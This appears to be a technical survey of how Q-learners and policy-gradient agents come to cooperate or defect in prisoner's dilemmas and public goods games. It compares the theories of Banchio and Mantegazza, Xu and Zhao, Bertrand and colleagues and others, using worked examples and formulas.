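In simulations, pairs of learners without memory often cooperate for most of a run of 100,000 rounds. The cooperation comes from errors in the agents' estimates. Researchers disagree about why these errors persist and whether they would eventually disappear.

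### Learning from satisfaction

In the Bush–Mosteller model, an early approach, the agent compares each payoff with an aspiration level. It becomes more likely to repeat its last action if the payoff is higher than that level, and less likely if it is lower. Michael Macy and Andreas Flache applied the model to social dilemmas in 2002, and Luis Izquierdo and colleagues later analyzed its dynamics mathematically.

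In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, two agents with an aspiration level of 2.5 each earn 3 from mutual cooperation and become more likely to cooperate. After mutual defection, both earn 2 and become less likely to defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and becomes more likely to defect again, while the cooperator earns 1 and becomes less likely to cooperate. Both agents therefore move towards cooperation when their choices match and towards defection when they differ. A lucky run of matching choices can lead to lasting cooperation, even though defecting would have earned each agent more in every round.

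*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) describes a related 1998 result by Karandikar and colleagues. In their model, each agent's aspiration level is a slowly moving average of its own past payoffs, with occasional random shocks. If the aspiration level moves slowly enough, cooperation is the only stable outcome in the long run. When agents are used to the payoff from mutual cooperation, the payoff from mutual defection falls short of their aspirations, so they keep switching actions until they cooperate again.

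A Q-learner has no separate aspiration level, but Compte suggests viewing its two estimates as aspirations, each attached to one action. Q-learners leave mutual defection less easily than learners with a separate aspiration level, because when one agent cooperates alone, its partner earns T, which only raises the partner's estimate for defecting.

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) studied an idealized version of Q-learning in two-player, two-action games in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*. An ε-greedy agent is awkward to analyze mathematically because its behavior changes abruptly when the estimated value of one action overtakes that of the other. The dynamics at that crossing point turned out to be central to explaining cooperation.

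### How outdated estimates restore cooperation

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, gave two agents, Alice and Bob, $2 each. Both decide whether to put their money into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. This is the linear public goods game with two players, and its payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
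|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2g each | Alice g, Bob 2 + g |
| Alice defects | Alice 2 + g, Bob g | 2 each |

Defecting earns 2 − g more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. At g = 1.2 the advantage is 0.8, and at g = 1.8 it is only 0.2, compared with a payoff of 3.6 from mutual cooperation.

They simulated ε-greedy Q-learners with ε = 0.1, a learning rate α of 0.05 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. All initial estimates were above the highest value the agents could sustain, so that the agents would try both actions. The agents settled on mutual defection only when g was low. At higher g they cooperated most of the time, with irregular spells of defection, even in the last 20,000 of 100,000 rounds.

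The authors call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. The following example shows one cycle with g = 1.8, α = 0.1 and γ = 0. Setting γ to 0 puts the estimates on the same scale as the payoffs. Both agents have been cooperating, and each has learned from occasional exploration that defecting against a cooperator yields a high payoff.

| Round | Choices and payoffs | Alice's estimates afterwards | Bob's estimates afterwards |
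|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Cooperate 3.60, defect 3.59 | Cooperate 3.60, defect 3.50 |
| 1 | Alice explores defection and earns 3.8; Bob cooperates and earns 1.8 | Cooperate 3.60, defect 3.61 | Cooperate 3.42, defect 3.50 |
| 2 | Both defect and earn 2 | Cooperate 3.60, defect 3.45 | Cooperate 3.42, defect 3.35 |
| 3 | Both cooperate and earn 3.6 | Cooperate 3.60, defect 3.45 | Cooperate 3.44, defect 3.35 |

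In round 1 Alice's estimate for defecting overtakes her estimate for cooperating. Bob's loss also brings his estimate for cooperating below his estimate for defecting, so both switch to defecting at almost the same time. In round 2 mutual defection lowers both estimates for defecting. Alice's estimate for cooperating stays at 3.60 because she has not cooperated since Bob began to defect. Both agents now rank cooperation higher and return to it together, so Alice never discovers that cooperating against a defector earns only 1.8. Later exploration raises the estimates for defecting again, and another cycle begins.

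The agents update their estimates for cooperating and defecting at very different rates. With ε = 0.1, an agent that prefers defection cooperates in only 5 per cent of rounds, so it updates its estimate for defecting 19 times as often. If both agents return to cooperation within a few rounds, neither has time to correct its estimate for cooperating.

To find out when the cycles persist, Banchio and Mantegazza studied a limit in which updates become more frequent and each one becomes smaller, so that the randomness averages out. They also assumed that both agents start with the same estimates. In this limit, cooperation can persist only if the exploration rate is below

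1 − √((2 − g)/g).

Above that rate, both agents end up preferring defection from any starting point. Below it, some starting points lead to mutual defection and others to a state in which the two estimates are equal. Agents in that state prefer cooperation for a fixed share of the time, always at least half. The paper's formulas give these values:

| g | Gain from defecting | Exploration rate that rules out cooperation | Share of time agents prefer cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
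|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 18% | 86% |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 35% | 95% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 50% | 98% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 67% | 99% |

The shares exclude the effect of exploration. With exploration included, the agents at g = 1.8 would cooperate in about 94 per cent of rounds. At ε = 0.1 the theory allows cooperation for any g above about 1.1, although the dominant action is the same throughout.

### Updating both estimates at once

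The learners described so far update asynchronously, meaning each revises only the estimate for the action it just took. A synchronous learner also calculates what the other action would have earned against the partner's actual choice, and updates both estimates.

This removes the mechanism behind the cycles. In the game above, defecting earns 2 − g more against either choice, and the future-value term cancels out. If Δ is the estimate for defecting minus the estimate for cooperating, every round changes it to

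(1 − α) × Δ + α × (2 − g).

At g = 1.8 and α = 0.1, a gap of −0.10 rises to −0.07, −0.04 and −0.02 over the first three rounds, and to slightly above zero after the fourth. It then keeps rising towards 0.2. The agent ends up defecting permanently, whatever its partner does, because it makes the same comparison as the proof of dominance.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that in any game where every player has a dominant action, a learner of the kind they study finds its dominant action if it updates all its estimates at the same rate and every player keeps exploring. Choosing every action equally often would also equalize the rates, but the agent would then act at random. Synchronous updating, in which the agent updates its estimates for all actions at once, avoids the random play but requires the agent to know the payoffs and be able to infer what its partner did.

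The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had already found this contrast in simulations of price-setting firms. Synchronous learners arrived at competitive prices, while asynchronous learners kept prices higher. Banchio and Mantegazza reduce the setting to two firms that each charge either 0.5 or 2. If both charge 2, each earns 1, and if both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 1.25 and leaves the rival with nothing, so this too is a prisoner's dilemma. Asynchronous learners can settle at the high price, while synchronous learners always end at the low one.

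The result does not extend to every game. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) cites auction simulations by Decarolis and colleagues in which synchronous updating reduced competition among bidders. That auction has several equilibria, so accurate estimates alone do not determine which one the bidders reach.

### Does the cooperation last?

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Xu and Zhao argue that asynchronous learners also reach mutual defection if they explore for long enough. They study a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition, and analyze the learning process directly instead of smoothing it.

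Without exploration, the agents eventually settle in a state where both repeat the same action and their estimates no longer change. That action can be cooperation. If both agents estimate cooperation at its true long-run value and defection at anything lower, they cooperate forever. A researcher who stops exploration too early may therefore record permanent cooperation that further exploration might have undone.

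Xu and Zhao then let the agents explore with a small constant probability ε, so the pair occasionally moves from one settled state to another. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the agents spend in it does not vanish as ε approaches zero. They prove that the only such state is the "Nash state", in which both agents defect and both correctly estimate what cooperating against a defector would earn.

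The proof compares how many simultaneous explorations the agents need to leave each state. At g = 1.8 and γ = 0, agents in the Nash state estimate 2 for defecting and 1.8 for cooperating. If Alice explores cooperation alone, she earns 1.8, which matches her estimate. The agents learn that mutual cooperation yields 3.6 only if both explore it at once. A chain of single explorations leads from any other settled state to the Nash state. Joint exploration is 20 times rarer than exploration by one particular agent at ε = 0.1 and 200,000 times rarer at ε = 0.00001, where the agents hardly ever leave mutual defection.

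Cooperation can collapse if one number in the worked cycle changes. Suppose that Bob's estimate for defecting starts at 2 instead of 3.50. After exploring, Alice prefers to defect, but Bob keeps cooperating until his estimate for cooperating falls from 3.60 to just below 2, which takes 21 rounds. Alice soon tries cooperation again, but Bob is now defecting and continues to do so, so her estimate for cooperating falls as well. Without further exploration, both then defect permanently. The coupling in the original example depended on both agents switching at nearly the same time.

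### Why defection can take so long to arrive

Xu and Zhao find that, in price competition, the time agents need to reach the Nash state grows faster than exponentially when the discount factor is high. They attribute the delay to exploration, which can undo what the agents have learned.

This happens because the target of each Q-learning update is the payoff just received plus γ times the agent's highest current estimate. With γ = 0.9 and g = 1.8, an agent's estimate for cooperating is 36 after a long run of mutual cooperation. Suppose its estimate for defecting has fallen to 30, and it then explores defection in a round when its partner also defects. The payoff is only 2, but the target is 2 + 0.9 × 36 = 34.4, so the estimate for defecting rises. With γ = 0, the target would be 2.

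Exploration can therefore move the agents either towards the Nash state or away from it. Xu and Zhao approximate the process by a random walk of length L, in which each exploration moves the pair one step closer with probability p and one step back with probability q. From the far end of the walk, the expected number of explorations is

L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)² × [(q/p)^L − 1].

If L = 20, p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the agents need 180 explorations on average. If p and q are swapped, they need about 99,500. Doubling L to 40 raises the first figure to 380 and the second to more than 330 million. A higher discount factor increases L and lowers p − q, and the waiting time becomes far longer once p − q is negative.

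The authors fitted this model to simulations of two firms choosing among 100 prices, and its predictions closely matched the observed times. They also found that the firms reached the competitive price in a reasonable time if at least one of them could not explore unprofitable prices. This supports their explanation, because the restriction removes the explorations that raise the estimates for poor actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always profitable in a single round, but as g approaches 2 the gain becomes so small that exploring defection has much the same effect as exploring an unprofitable price.

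### What the prisoner's dilemma simulations show

Xu and Zhao then returned to Banchio and Mantegazza's game and varied one setting at a time. They measured how often agents preferred cooperation in the final fifth of each run. They made runs longer when the exploration rate was lower, so that agents with the same learning rate explored the same number of times, about 10,000 at α = 0.05. At ε = 0.00001, this takes a billion rounds.

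| Setting varied | Prediction from the smooth limit | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration cut from 0.1 to 0.00001 (α = 0.05, γ = 0.99) | More cooperation, over a wider range of g | Less cooperation at moderate g; it appears only from g of about 1.6 |
| Discount factor cut from 0.99 to 0.01 (α = 0.05, ε = 0.1) | No change | Much less cooperation at g of 1.6 or below |
| Learning rate cut from 0.05 to 0.005 (γ = 0.99, ε = 0.00001) | Closer agreement with the theory | Cooperation appears only from g of about 1.8 |

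The last result is the hardest to reconcile with Banchio and Mantegazza's theory, because the theory describes what happens as the learning rate approaches zero. Xu and Zhao also ran the agents at the lower learning rate until they reached mutual defection, which the agents did even at g = 1.87. At that value, defecting is worth only 0.07 more than cooperating, on a scale that sets S to 0 and R to 1.

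Xu and Zhao acknowledge that the formulas match the simulated cooperation well at the original exploration and learning rates, so these simulations do not show that the original cooperation was an artifact. Agents with ordinary settings do cooperate for tens of thousands of rounds, but that is not enough evidence that they would do so indefinitely.

### Starting points and ways of exploring

Banchio and Mantegazza's agents began with high estimates, which initially favored cooperation. Compte started both agents with a slight preference for defection, in a game with T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −0.5. He ran 90 simulations of 10,000 rounds for each combination of learning and exploration rates.

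With a learning rate of α = 0.1, no pair left mutual defection at any exploration rate ε from 0.025 to 0.2. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, 92 per cent of pairs left it, because a single joint exploration can be enough to make the agents value cooperation more highly than defection. But faster learning also made them abandon cooperation sooner. The average payoff in those runs was 1.16, which in this game means that the agents cooperated about 16 per cent of the time.

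Compte also describes how agents regain cooperation when they do not switch together. In what he calls disorganized phases, they mostly alternate between mutual and one-sided defection while their estimates remain high. As in the Bush–Mosteller example, matching choices make cooperation look relatively better to both agents, and differing choices make it look worse. If the agents' estimates realign, cooperation resumes. If the phase lasts too long, the estimates fall too far and both agents become stuck in defection.

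The exploration rule also matters. Under ε-greedy exploration, an agent tries a poor action equally often whether that action's estimated value is slightly or far below the best. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of the action's estimated value divided by a "temperature", so it rarely tries actions with very low estimates.

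The Boltzmann rule can reverse the long-run prediction, because leaving mutual defection no longer requires a much rarer event than leaving cooperation. With g = 1.8, γ = 0 and a temperature of 0.1, two cooperating agents that estimate cooperation at 3.6 and defection at 2 each explore defection about once in 9 million rounds. At the Nash state, where they estimate defection at 2 and cooperation at 1.8, both explore cooperation in the same round about once in 70 rounds.

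In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) finds that the learning rate and the payoffs together determine whether memoryless learners cooperate or defect in the limit as they stop experimenting. According to Xu and Zhao, the cooperative outcome can be stochastically stable in Dolgopolov's model under Boltzmann exploration, which their own theorem excludes. In an earlier draft, Dolgopolov (2021) explains that Waltman and Kaymak had covered only high learning rates, at which a single experiment can switch the agents between cooperation and defection.

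Some Boltzmann learners may never settle. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) compares simulated agents in the prisoner's dilemma with earlier models, which predicted convergence to a single equilibrium within a few hundred steps. With a discount factor of 0.8 and initial estimates of zero, some pairs still appeared to have settled on mutual cooperation after 100,000 steps, but this was temporary. Learners can also begin to oscillate after millions of steps.

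### Where the explanations conflict

The central theorems of Banchio and Mantegazza and of Xu and Zhao can both be true because they take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza keep the exploration rate fixed and let the learning rate approach zero. Random differences between the agents then average out, so two agents that start with the same estimates remain identical, and they can continue switching actions simultaneously forever. Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed and let the exploration rate approach zero. Single explorations can then make the agents' estimates diverge, and once both agents defect, they can escape only by exploring at the same time, which becomes vanishingly rare.

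Dolgopolov takes the same kind of limit as Xu and Zhao but allows a wider range of exploration rules, so his different conclusion does not contradict theirs. Compte's results also fit both theories. In Banchio and Mantegazza's limit, agents cannot leave mutual defection because they never explore at exactly the same time, and Compte's slowest learners never left it either.

The disagreement is about which theory explains agents with ordinary settings. Banchio and Mantegazza hold that the cycles sustain cooperation. Xu and Zhao regard the cycles as a symptom, because the agents' estimates can move closer to the Nash state even while their actions keep cycling. The simulations support Xu and Zhao here, since lower exploration and lower learning rates both reduced cooperation at moderate g, contrary to the smooth limit's predictions. But Xu and Zhao's long-run prediction is of little use for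 a run of 100,000 rounds when the gain from defecting is small and the discount factor is high. The cooperation rate in such a run depends heavily on the initial estimates, the exploration rule and the learning rate, none of which affects which action is dominant.

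## What do learners that remember the last round learn?

An agent that remembers the previous round can retaliate, so a selfish partner may have good reason to cooperate with it. Reinforcement learners have played the repeated prisoner's dilemma since at least 1996, when Sandholm and Crites published *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Most mathematical results on learners with one round of memory are much more recent.

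When agents remember the last round, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria of the same game, so the payoffs no longer determine what the agents will learn.

### Eight estimates and three equilibria

A memory-one Q-learner distinguishes four states: both players cooperated, both defected, only the agent defected, or only its partner did. With two actions in each state, it keeps eight value estimates and can follow any of 16 strategies, so there are 256 possible pairs of strategies for two agents.

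Usui and Ueda identified three symmetric equilibria at which learning can stop: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. In their model, the two agents take turns learning the best reply to the other's strategy, which stays fixed during that turn. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if this process leaves it unchanged. Usui and Ueda did not determine whether two different strategies can also form an equilibrium.

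The process can lead to defection when both agents start with tit-for-tat. With T = 6, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate in every state, even after a one-sided defection, because this ends the retaliation soonest. The partner's best reply to an agent that always cooperates is to always defect, and the first agent's best reply to that is also to always defect. The agents therefore reach permanent defection after three turns of learning.

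Such an equilibrium requires each agent's strategy to choose the best action in every state, even states the two agents would never reach by following their strategies. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) gives this requirement as the reason the equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium. Q-learning can find one if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its partner starts with a suitable strategy.

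An agent with too little experience can learn the wrong strategy. In one of Usui and Ueda's simulations, with the payoffs above and γ = 0.2, a Q-learner learned grim trigger against a grim-trigger partner, although defection was the best reply. Its first defection made the partner defect permanently, so the agent had only one chance to update its estimate of the value of defecting after mutual cooperation. With a learning rate of 0.2 and an initial estimate of zero, the payoff of 6 raised that estimate to only 1.2, far below its true value of 6.25. When the partner made mistakes in 1 per cent of rounds, mutual cooperation could resume, and the agent gained enough experience to learn to always defect.

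The payoffs still determine which equilibria are possible. Choosing the widely used values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 rules out win-stay lose-shift, the one cooperative equilibrium that recovers quickly from accidental defections, because it would need a discount factor above 1.

### From mutual defection to cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues asked whether agents that begin by always defecting can learn to cooperate. They used Banchio and Mantegazza's game with g = 1.8, so T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8, and a discount factor of 0.6. All three equilibria exist with these values. Both players use the same table of estimates, which is called self-play.

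Their first theorem covers agents that never explore. It proves that the agents will learn win-stay lose-shift if their initial estimates are optimistic, within certain limits. In this game permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 9. Suppose that the learning rate α is 0.1 and that the agents start with these estimates:

- after mutual defection, 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating;
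- after mutual cooperation, 8 for defecting and 7.5 for cooperating.

The update rule then produces the following sequence.

| Rounds | After mutual defection | After mutual cooperation | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | Defect | Does not occur | The estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 7 to just below 6 |
| 18–23 | Cooperate | Defect | The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8 to 7.42 |
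| 24 onwards | Cooperate | Cooperate | The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 7.5 towards 9 |

At first, mutual defection earns less than the agents estimated. Once their estimate for defecting drops below 6, they try cooperation. They now follow what Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift, a strategy of cooperating after mutual defection and defecting in every other state. The two agents then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Defecting after mutual cooperation now earns only 2, because the partner defects too, so the estimate for defecting there falls until it is lower than the estimate for cooperating.

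The agents learn to cooperate only if their initial estimates lie in the right range. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started below 5, the agents would never leave mutual defection, because the estimate for defecting would not fall that far. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started at 6 instead of 7.5, the agents would alternate between cooperating and defecting forever, because alternation keeps the value of defecting at about 6.5. The same game can therefore produce long-run cooperation rates of 0, 50 or 100 per cent, depending only on the initial estimates.

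A programmer can choose the starting values in a table but has much less control over those of a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues therefore suggest first training the agent against a partner that acts at random. In this game, this would give estimates of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state. The agent would begin by always defecting, but its estimates would be well above the 5 that it can earn by defecting against a copy of itself. Applying the update rule to these values also leads to win-stay lose-shift, although 7.05 lies outside the theorem's limits for one of the estimates. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for the agents to learn to cooperate, but not all of them are necessary.

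### Adding exploration and neural networks

The second theorem allows exploration. If the exploration and learning rates are small enough, the agents very probably reach either win-stay lose-shift or lose-shift, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The proof bounds how far a few exploratory actions can move the estimates, and so shows that the agents stay close to the path they would have taken without exploring.

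This guarantee is weaker than the first. The theorem counts lose-shift as a cooperative strategy, but lose-shift is not an equilibrium, and two agents using it cooperate in only half of all rounds. The theorem also covers how the agents reach these strategies but not how long they keep them if they continue exploring.

Bertrand and colleagues then ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of several combinations of learning and exploration rates. Agents with optimistic initial values cooperated more often when both rates were low. None cooperated at the highest exploration rate, 0.2. Bertrand and colleagues define the exploration rate as the probability of taking the lower-ranked action, so 0.2 corresponds to ε = 0.4 under the ε-greedy rule described earlier.

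They also tested deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates. The network had 32 hidden units and trained against a random partner for 500 iterations, or 600 according to the paper's list of settings. It then played against itself while exploration fell from purely random play to a 1 per cent chance of taking the lower-ranked action. In five runs of 10,000 iterations, the agents moved from always defect to win-stay lose-shift, reaching it around iteration 6,000.

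The networks did not follow the learning path described in the theorems. They first learned to cooperate after a round in which they had cooperated and the partner had defected, and stopped doing so only at the end. The experiment therefore suggests that the outcome extends beyond tabular learners, but it is weak evidence that the proof explains why. Five runs of one design are also too few to show how often such networks would fail to cooperate.

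### How much depends on sharing one table

Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. A shared table makes both agents change strategy in the same round. With separate tables, one agent could try cooperation first, earn 1.8 against a partner that was still defecting, and go back to defecting. Memoryless learners could also return to cooperation when they happened to switch together, but here the shared table guarantees that both agents switch together.

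Sharing a table also limits what the agents can learn about punishment. If they never explore and start after mutual defection, they always choose the same action as each other, so neither ever experiences a one-sided defection. Their final strategy would punish one, but only because their initial estimates already favored defecting after it. The first theorem therefore shows how agents can learn the cooperative half of win-stay lose-shift when the retaliatory half is already in place.

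Two agents with separate estimates are a harder test. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studied such a pair using Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. An Expected SARSA agent uses the average of its estimates for the next state, weighted by how often it would choose each action, rather than the highest estimate, so its values account for the reward it loses by exploring.

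Their agents played games with R = 1 and P = 0. In one of these, T was 1.5 and S was −0.2. Barfuss and Meylahn's formula shows how exploration raises the discount factor that win-stay lose-shift needs in this game:

| Exploration rate ε | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | Impossible |

Even where the equilibrium exists, agents may not find it. Barfuss and Meylahn first removed random fluctuations by having the agents learn from average outcomes, and started them from 250 random sets of estimates. At most 40 to 50 per cent of these starting points led to win-stay lose-shift, and only when the learning and exploration rates were not too large (values below 0.1 were small enough). When the agents had perfect information and a learning rate of 1, they switched immediately to the best reply, and no choice of payoffs, discount factor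 or exploration rate raised the share above 1 in 64.

Barfuss and Meylahn then restored the fluctuations. Each agent collected a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds before updating its estimates, so random variation in its experience still affected what it learned. With a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.3 and an exploration rate of 0.1, the share of runs in win-stay lose-shift climbed above 80 per cent. The shares in always defect and grim trigger rose and then fell, which suggests agents were leaving those equilibria for the cooperative one. Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesise that fluctuations dislodge agents from win-stay lose-shift less easily than from the other two.

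These results partly answer the objection to self-play, because separate agents also learned to cooperate, and did so from random starting values. But the agents were extremely patient and used a different learning rule, so the simulations do not extend Bertrand and colleagues' theorems to separate Q-learners. The simulations also show that noise does not always favor defection. Rare exploration eventually led Xu and Zhao's memoryless learners to mutual defection, but when agents have memory, the cooperative equilibrium may be harder to disturb than mutual defection.

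### When play never settles

Agents that keep exploring and learning at constant rates can leave any strategy, so the share of runs that end in cooperation depends on when the researcher stops the runs. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) therefore measured the share of time that two separate Q-learners spend in each pair of strategies, which they call the pair's occupation time.

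They prove that, if the learning rate is small enough, the agents keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. They conjecture that the occupation times also settle at values that do not depend on the starting point. But the proof gives little direct support to their simulations. For the discount factors they simulated, it guarantees the result only for learning rates below 0.0004, and the main simulations used rates of 0.1 to 0.2.

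Meylahn and Schäfer predict which equilibrium agents will spend more time in by comparing how easily they can leave each one. An agent changes strategy when its estimated value for the worse action in some state exceeds its estimate for the better one. Random errors can reverse the order of these estimates more easily when the gap between the true values is smaller. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure an equilibrium's stability by the smallest gap across the four states.

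With almost no exploration, the gap under always defect is P − S in every state. Under win-stay lose-shift, the smallest gap is in the two states where the strategy calls for cooperation:

R − T + γ(R − P).

Win-stay lose-shift is the more stable of the two if this gap is larger than P − S, which requires

γ > (T − R + P − S)/(R − P).

This condition is stricter than the risk-dominance condition for grim trigger because it has the same numerator but a smaller denominator. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's game with R = 48, the discount factor must exceed 15/23, or about 0.65, although win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium at 0.09. With R = 40, the discount factor would have to exceed 1.53, which is impossible. Win-stay lose-shift can still be an equilibrium in that game, but on this measure it can never be more stable than always defect.

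Exploration changes the gaps, and the full boundary becomes

γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε) × [2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]).

Meylahn and Schäfer tested this boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. They ran each combination for 200 million rounds from ten sets of initial estimates. Grim trigger was practically absent, even though it is often an equilibrium. Always defect accounted for nearly all the uncooperative play.

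Meylahn and Schäfer measured accuracy with the macro F1 score. For each class, cooperation and defection, the F1 score combines the share of the rule's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of actual cases of that class that the rule identifies. The macro score is the average of the two F1 scores. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. They give an overall range of 0.85 to 0.95, but the result depends on what counts as cooperation.

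| When an outcome counts as cooperative | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategies take up most of the time spent in the five main strategy pairs | 0.91–0.92 |
| Mutual defection occurs in less than half of all rounds | About 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation occurs in at least half of all rounds | 0.6–0.7 |
| Mutual cooperation reaches at least half the level expected under win-stay lose-shift | 0.7–0.9 |

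The boundary is a good predictor of when agents stop mostly defecting, but a much weaker predictor of when they mostly cooperate. Near the boundary, on the side where it predicts cooperation, the agents spend a good deal of time in rounds where only one of them defects. The first definition also counts lose-shift as cooperative, as Bertrand and colleagues' second theorem does, even though two agents using it defect in every other round. Meylahn and Schäfer interpret the boundary as marking the move away from defection.

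### What the learning settings decide

In the game with R = 48 and a discount factor of γ = 0.75, always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are all equilibria. With the payoffs and discount factor fixed, the exploration rate ε can change whether Meylahn and Schäfer's measure favors cooperation or defection. With almost no exploration, the smallest gap is 15.25 under win-stay lose-shift and 13 under always defect, so the measure favors cooperation. At ε = 0.1, the gaps are 10.9 and 12.5, so it favors defection.

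Exploration also affects how long the initial values matter. Meylahn and Schäfer started agents with all estimates set to the highest possible value, the lowest, the values belonging to each equilibrium, or random values. They treated the starting point as forgotten if the occupation times of the main strategy pairs differed by less than 5 percentage points between runs. When learning and exploration rates were both low, the starting point was not forgotten even after 200 million rounds. Forgetting it took less exploration when the learning rate was higher and more when the discount factor was higher.

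Low exploration therefore makes win-stay lose-shift more stable, but it also preserves the influence of the initial estimates, so the agents may spend the whole experiment in whichever equilibrium they reached first. The boundary became less accurate under these conditions, with a macro F1 score of 0.85 when both rates were 0.05 and 0.82 when both were 0.025.

The learning rate affects the size of random errors and the time agents need to change strategy, but it does not appear in the boundary. In the worked example of self-play, the agents cooperate permanently from round 24 when α = 0.1 and from round 48 when α = 0.05. Separate agents that start from random estimates take far longer. Barfuss and Meylahn found that agents updating after every round took about a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, compared with about 100,000 for agents that learned in batches. An experiment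 that ended after 100,000 rounds could therefore find much less cooperation among agents that update every round than among batch learners, although both had the same equilibria available.

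## Do learners free-ride in groups?

Two agents can sustain cooperation by retaliating against each other. In a larger group, an agent that punishes one free-rider by withholding its own contribution also hurts everyone who kept contributing. For a single round, though, the benchmark is as clear as it is for two players, because free-riding is the dominant strategy in a linear public goods game as long as the marginal per-capita return, r/n, is below 1.

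Whether learners free-ride below that point depends mainly on how they learn. Policy-gradient agents, which directly adjust the probabilities of their actions, switch from free-riding to contributing when r/n is almost exactly 1. Q-learners that observe their neighbors start contributing when r/n is about 0.53 to 0.66. Most of this evidence comes from groups of five on a grid.

### Why a grid leaves the dominant action unchanged

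In these studies, each agent occupies one cell of a square grid, or lattice, whose edges wrap around. It starts a public goods game with its four nearest neighbors and joins the four games they start, so it belongs to five overlapping groups of five.

An agent gives up 1 for each unit it contributes to a game and gets back r/5. Contributing one unit to each of the five games therefore changes its payoff by 5 × (r/5 − 1) = r − 5. This is negative whenever r is below 5, whatever the neighbors do in that round.

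The grid matters over many rounds because neighbors meet repeatedly and can respond to one another. In a fixed group of five with a discount factor γ of 0.9, grim trigger can sustain full contribution when r is at least about 1.09. Free-riding is therefore the sole prediction below r = 5 only if agents cannot respond to the past.

### Agents that switch where dominance ends

In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained 40,000 agents on a grid with proximal policy optimization (PPO). This policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if it earned more than expected, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward. In the multi-agent version, MAPPO, the critic sees the whole grid during training, but each agent's reward is still its own payoff.

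At each value of r, Yang and colleagues ran each method 50 times. With both methods, the agents ended up free-riding when r was below 5 and contributing when it was above 5. At exactly r = 5, an average of 42.5 per cent of the MAPPO agents contributed. That rate is consistent with theory, because a contributor then gets back exactly what it put in, so a selfish agent has no reason to prefer either action.

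The agents could have cooperated at lower values of r. Their discount factor was 0.99, and they observed their own last action, the number of contributors in their group and the share of contributors on the whole grid, which was enough information to punish free-riding. But they learned the one-shot equilibrium, which is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

Exploration changed the result. PPO agents often receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, equal to a weight ρ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. In the main runs ρ was 0.001. When Yang and colleagues raised it above 0.01, some agents contributed at r below 5, and at r above 5 the population approached full contribution more slowly. They suggest that exploration helps the agents escape from universal free-riding. But the bonus also gives agents a direct reason to contribute some of the time. In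 a single round, an agent that maximizes its payoff plus this bonus contributes with probability

1 / (1 + e^((5 − r)/ρ)).

At r = 4.4, this is 23 per cent if ρ = 0.5 and almost zero if ρ = 0.001. PPO only approximates such an agent, but the formula shows that contributions below r = 5 can reflect only the size of the bonus.

### Q-learners and imitators

Yang and colleagues also tested Q-learners on the same grid. Some contributed even at low r, and slightly fewer than half did at r = 4.4. The share never exceeded 60 per cent, even at r = 6, where each unit contributed returns 1.2 to its contributor and contributing is the dominant strategy. The Q-learners contributed more than game theory predicts below r = 5 and less than it predicts above, so their contributions at low r are weak evidence that they had learned to cooperate for mutual benefit.

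Yang and colleagues' Q-learners may not have had enough time to learn. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that about half of their agents contributed at first and that the share fell only later. In a similar model, described in the next part, the share began to fall rapidly after about 10,000 steps. Yang and colleagues give a training length of 1,000 iterations. If their Q-learners also trained for that long, the researchers may have measured behavior that was still changing.

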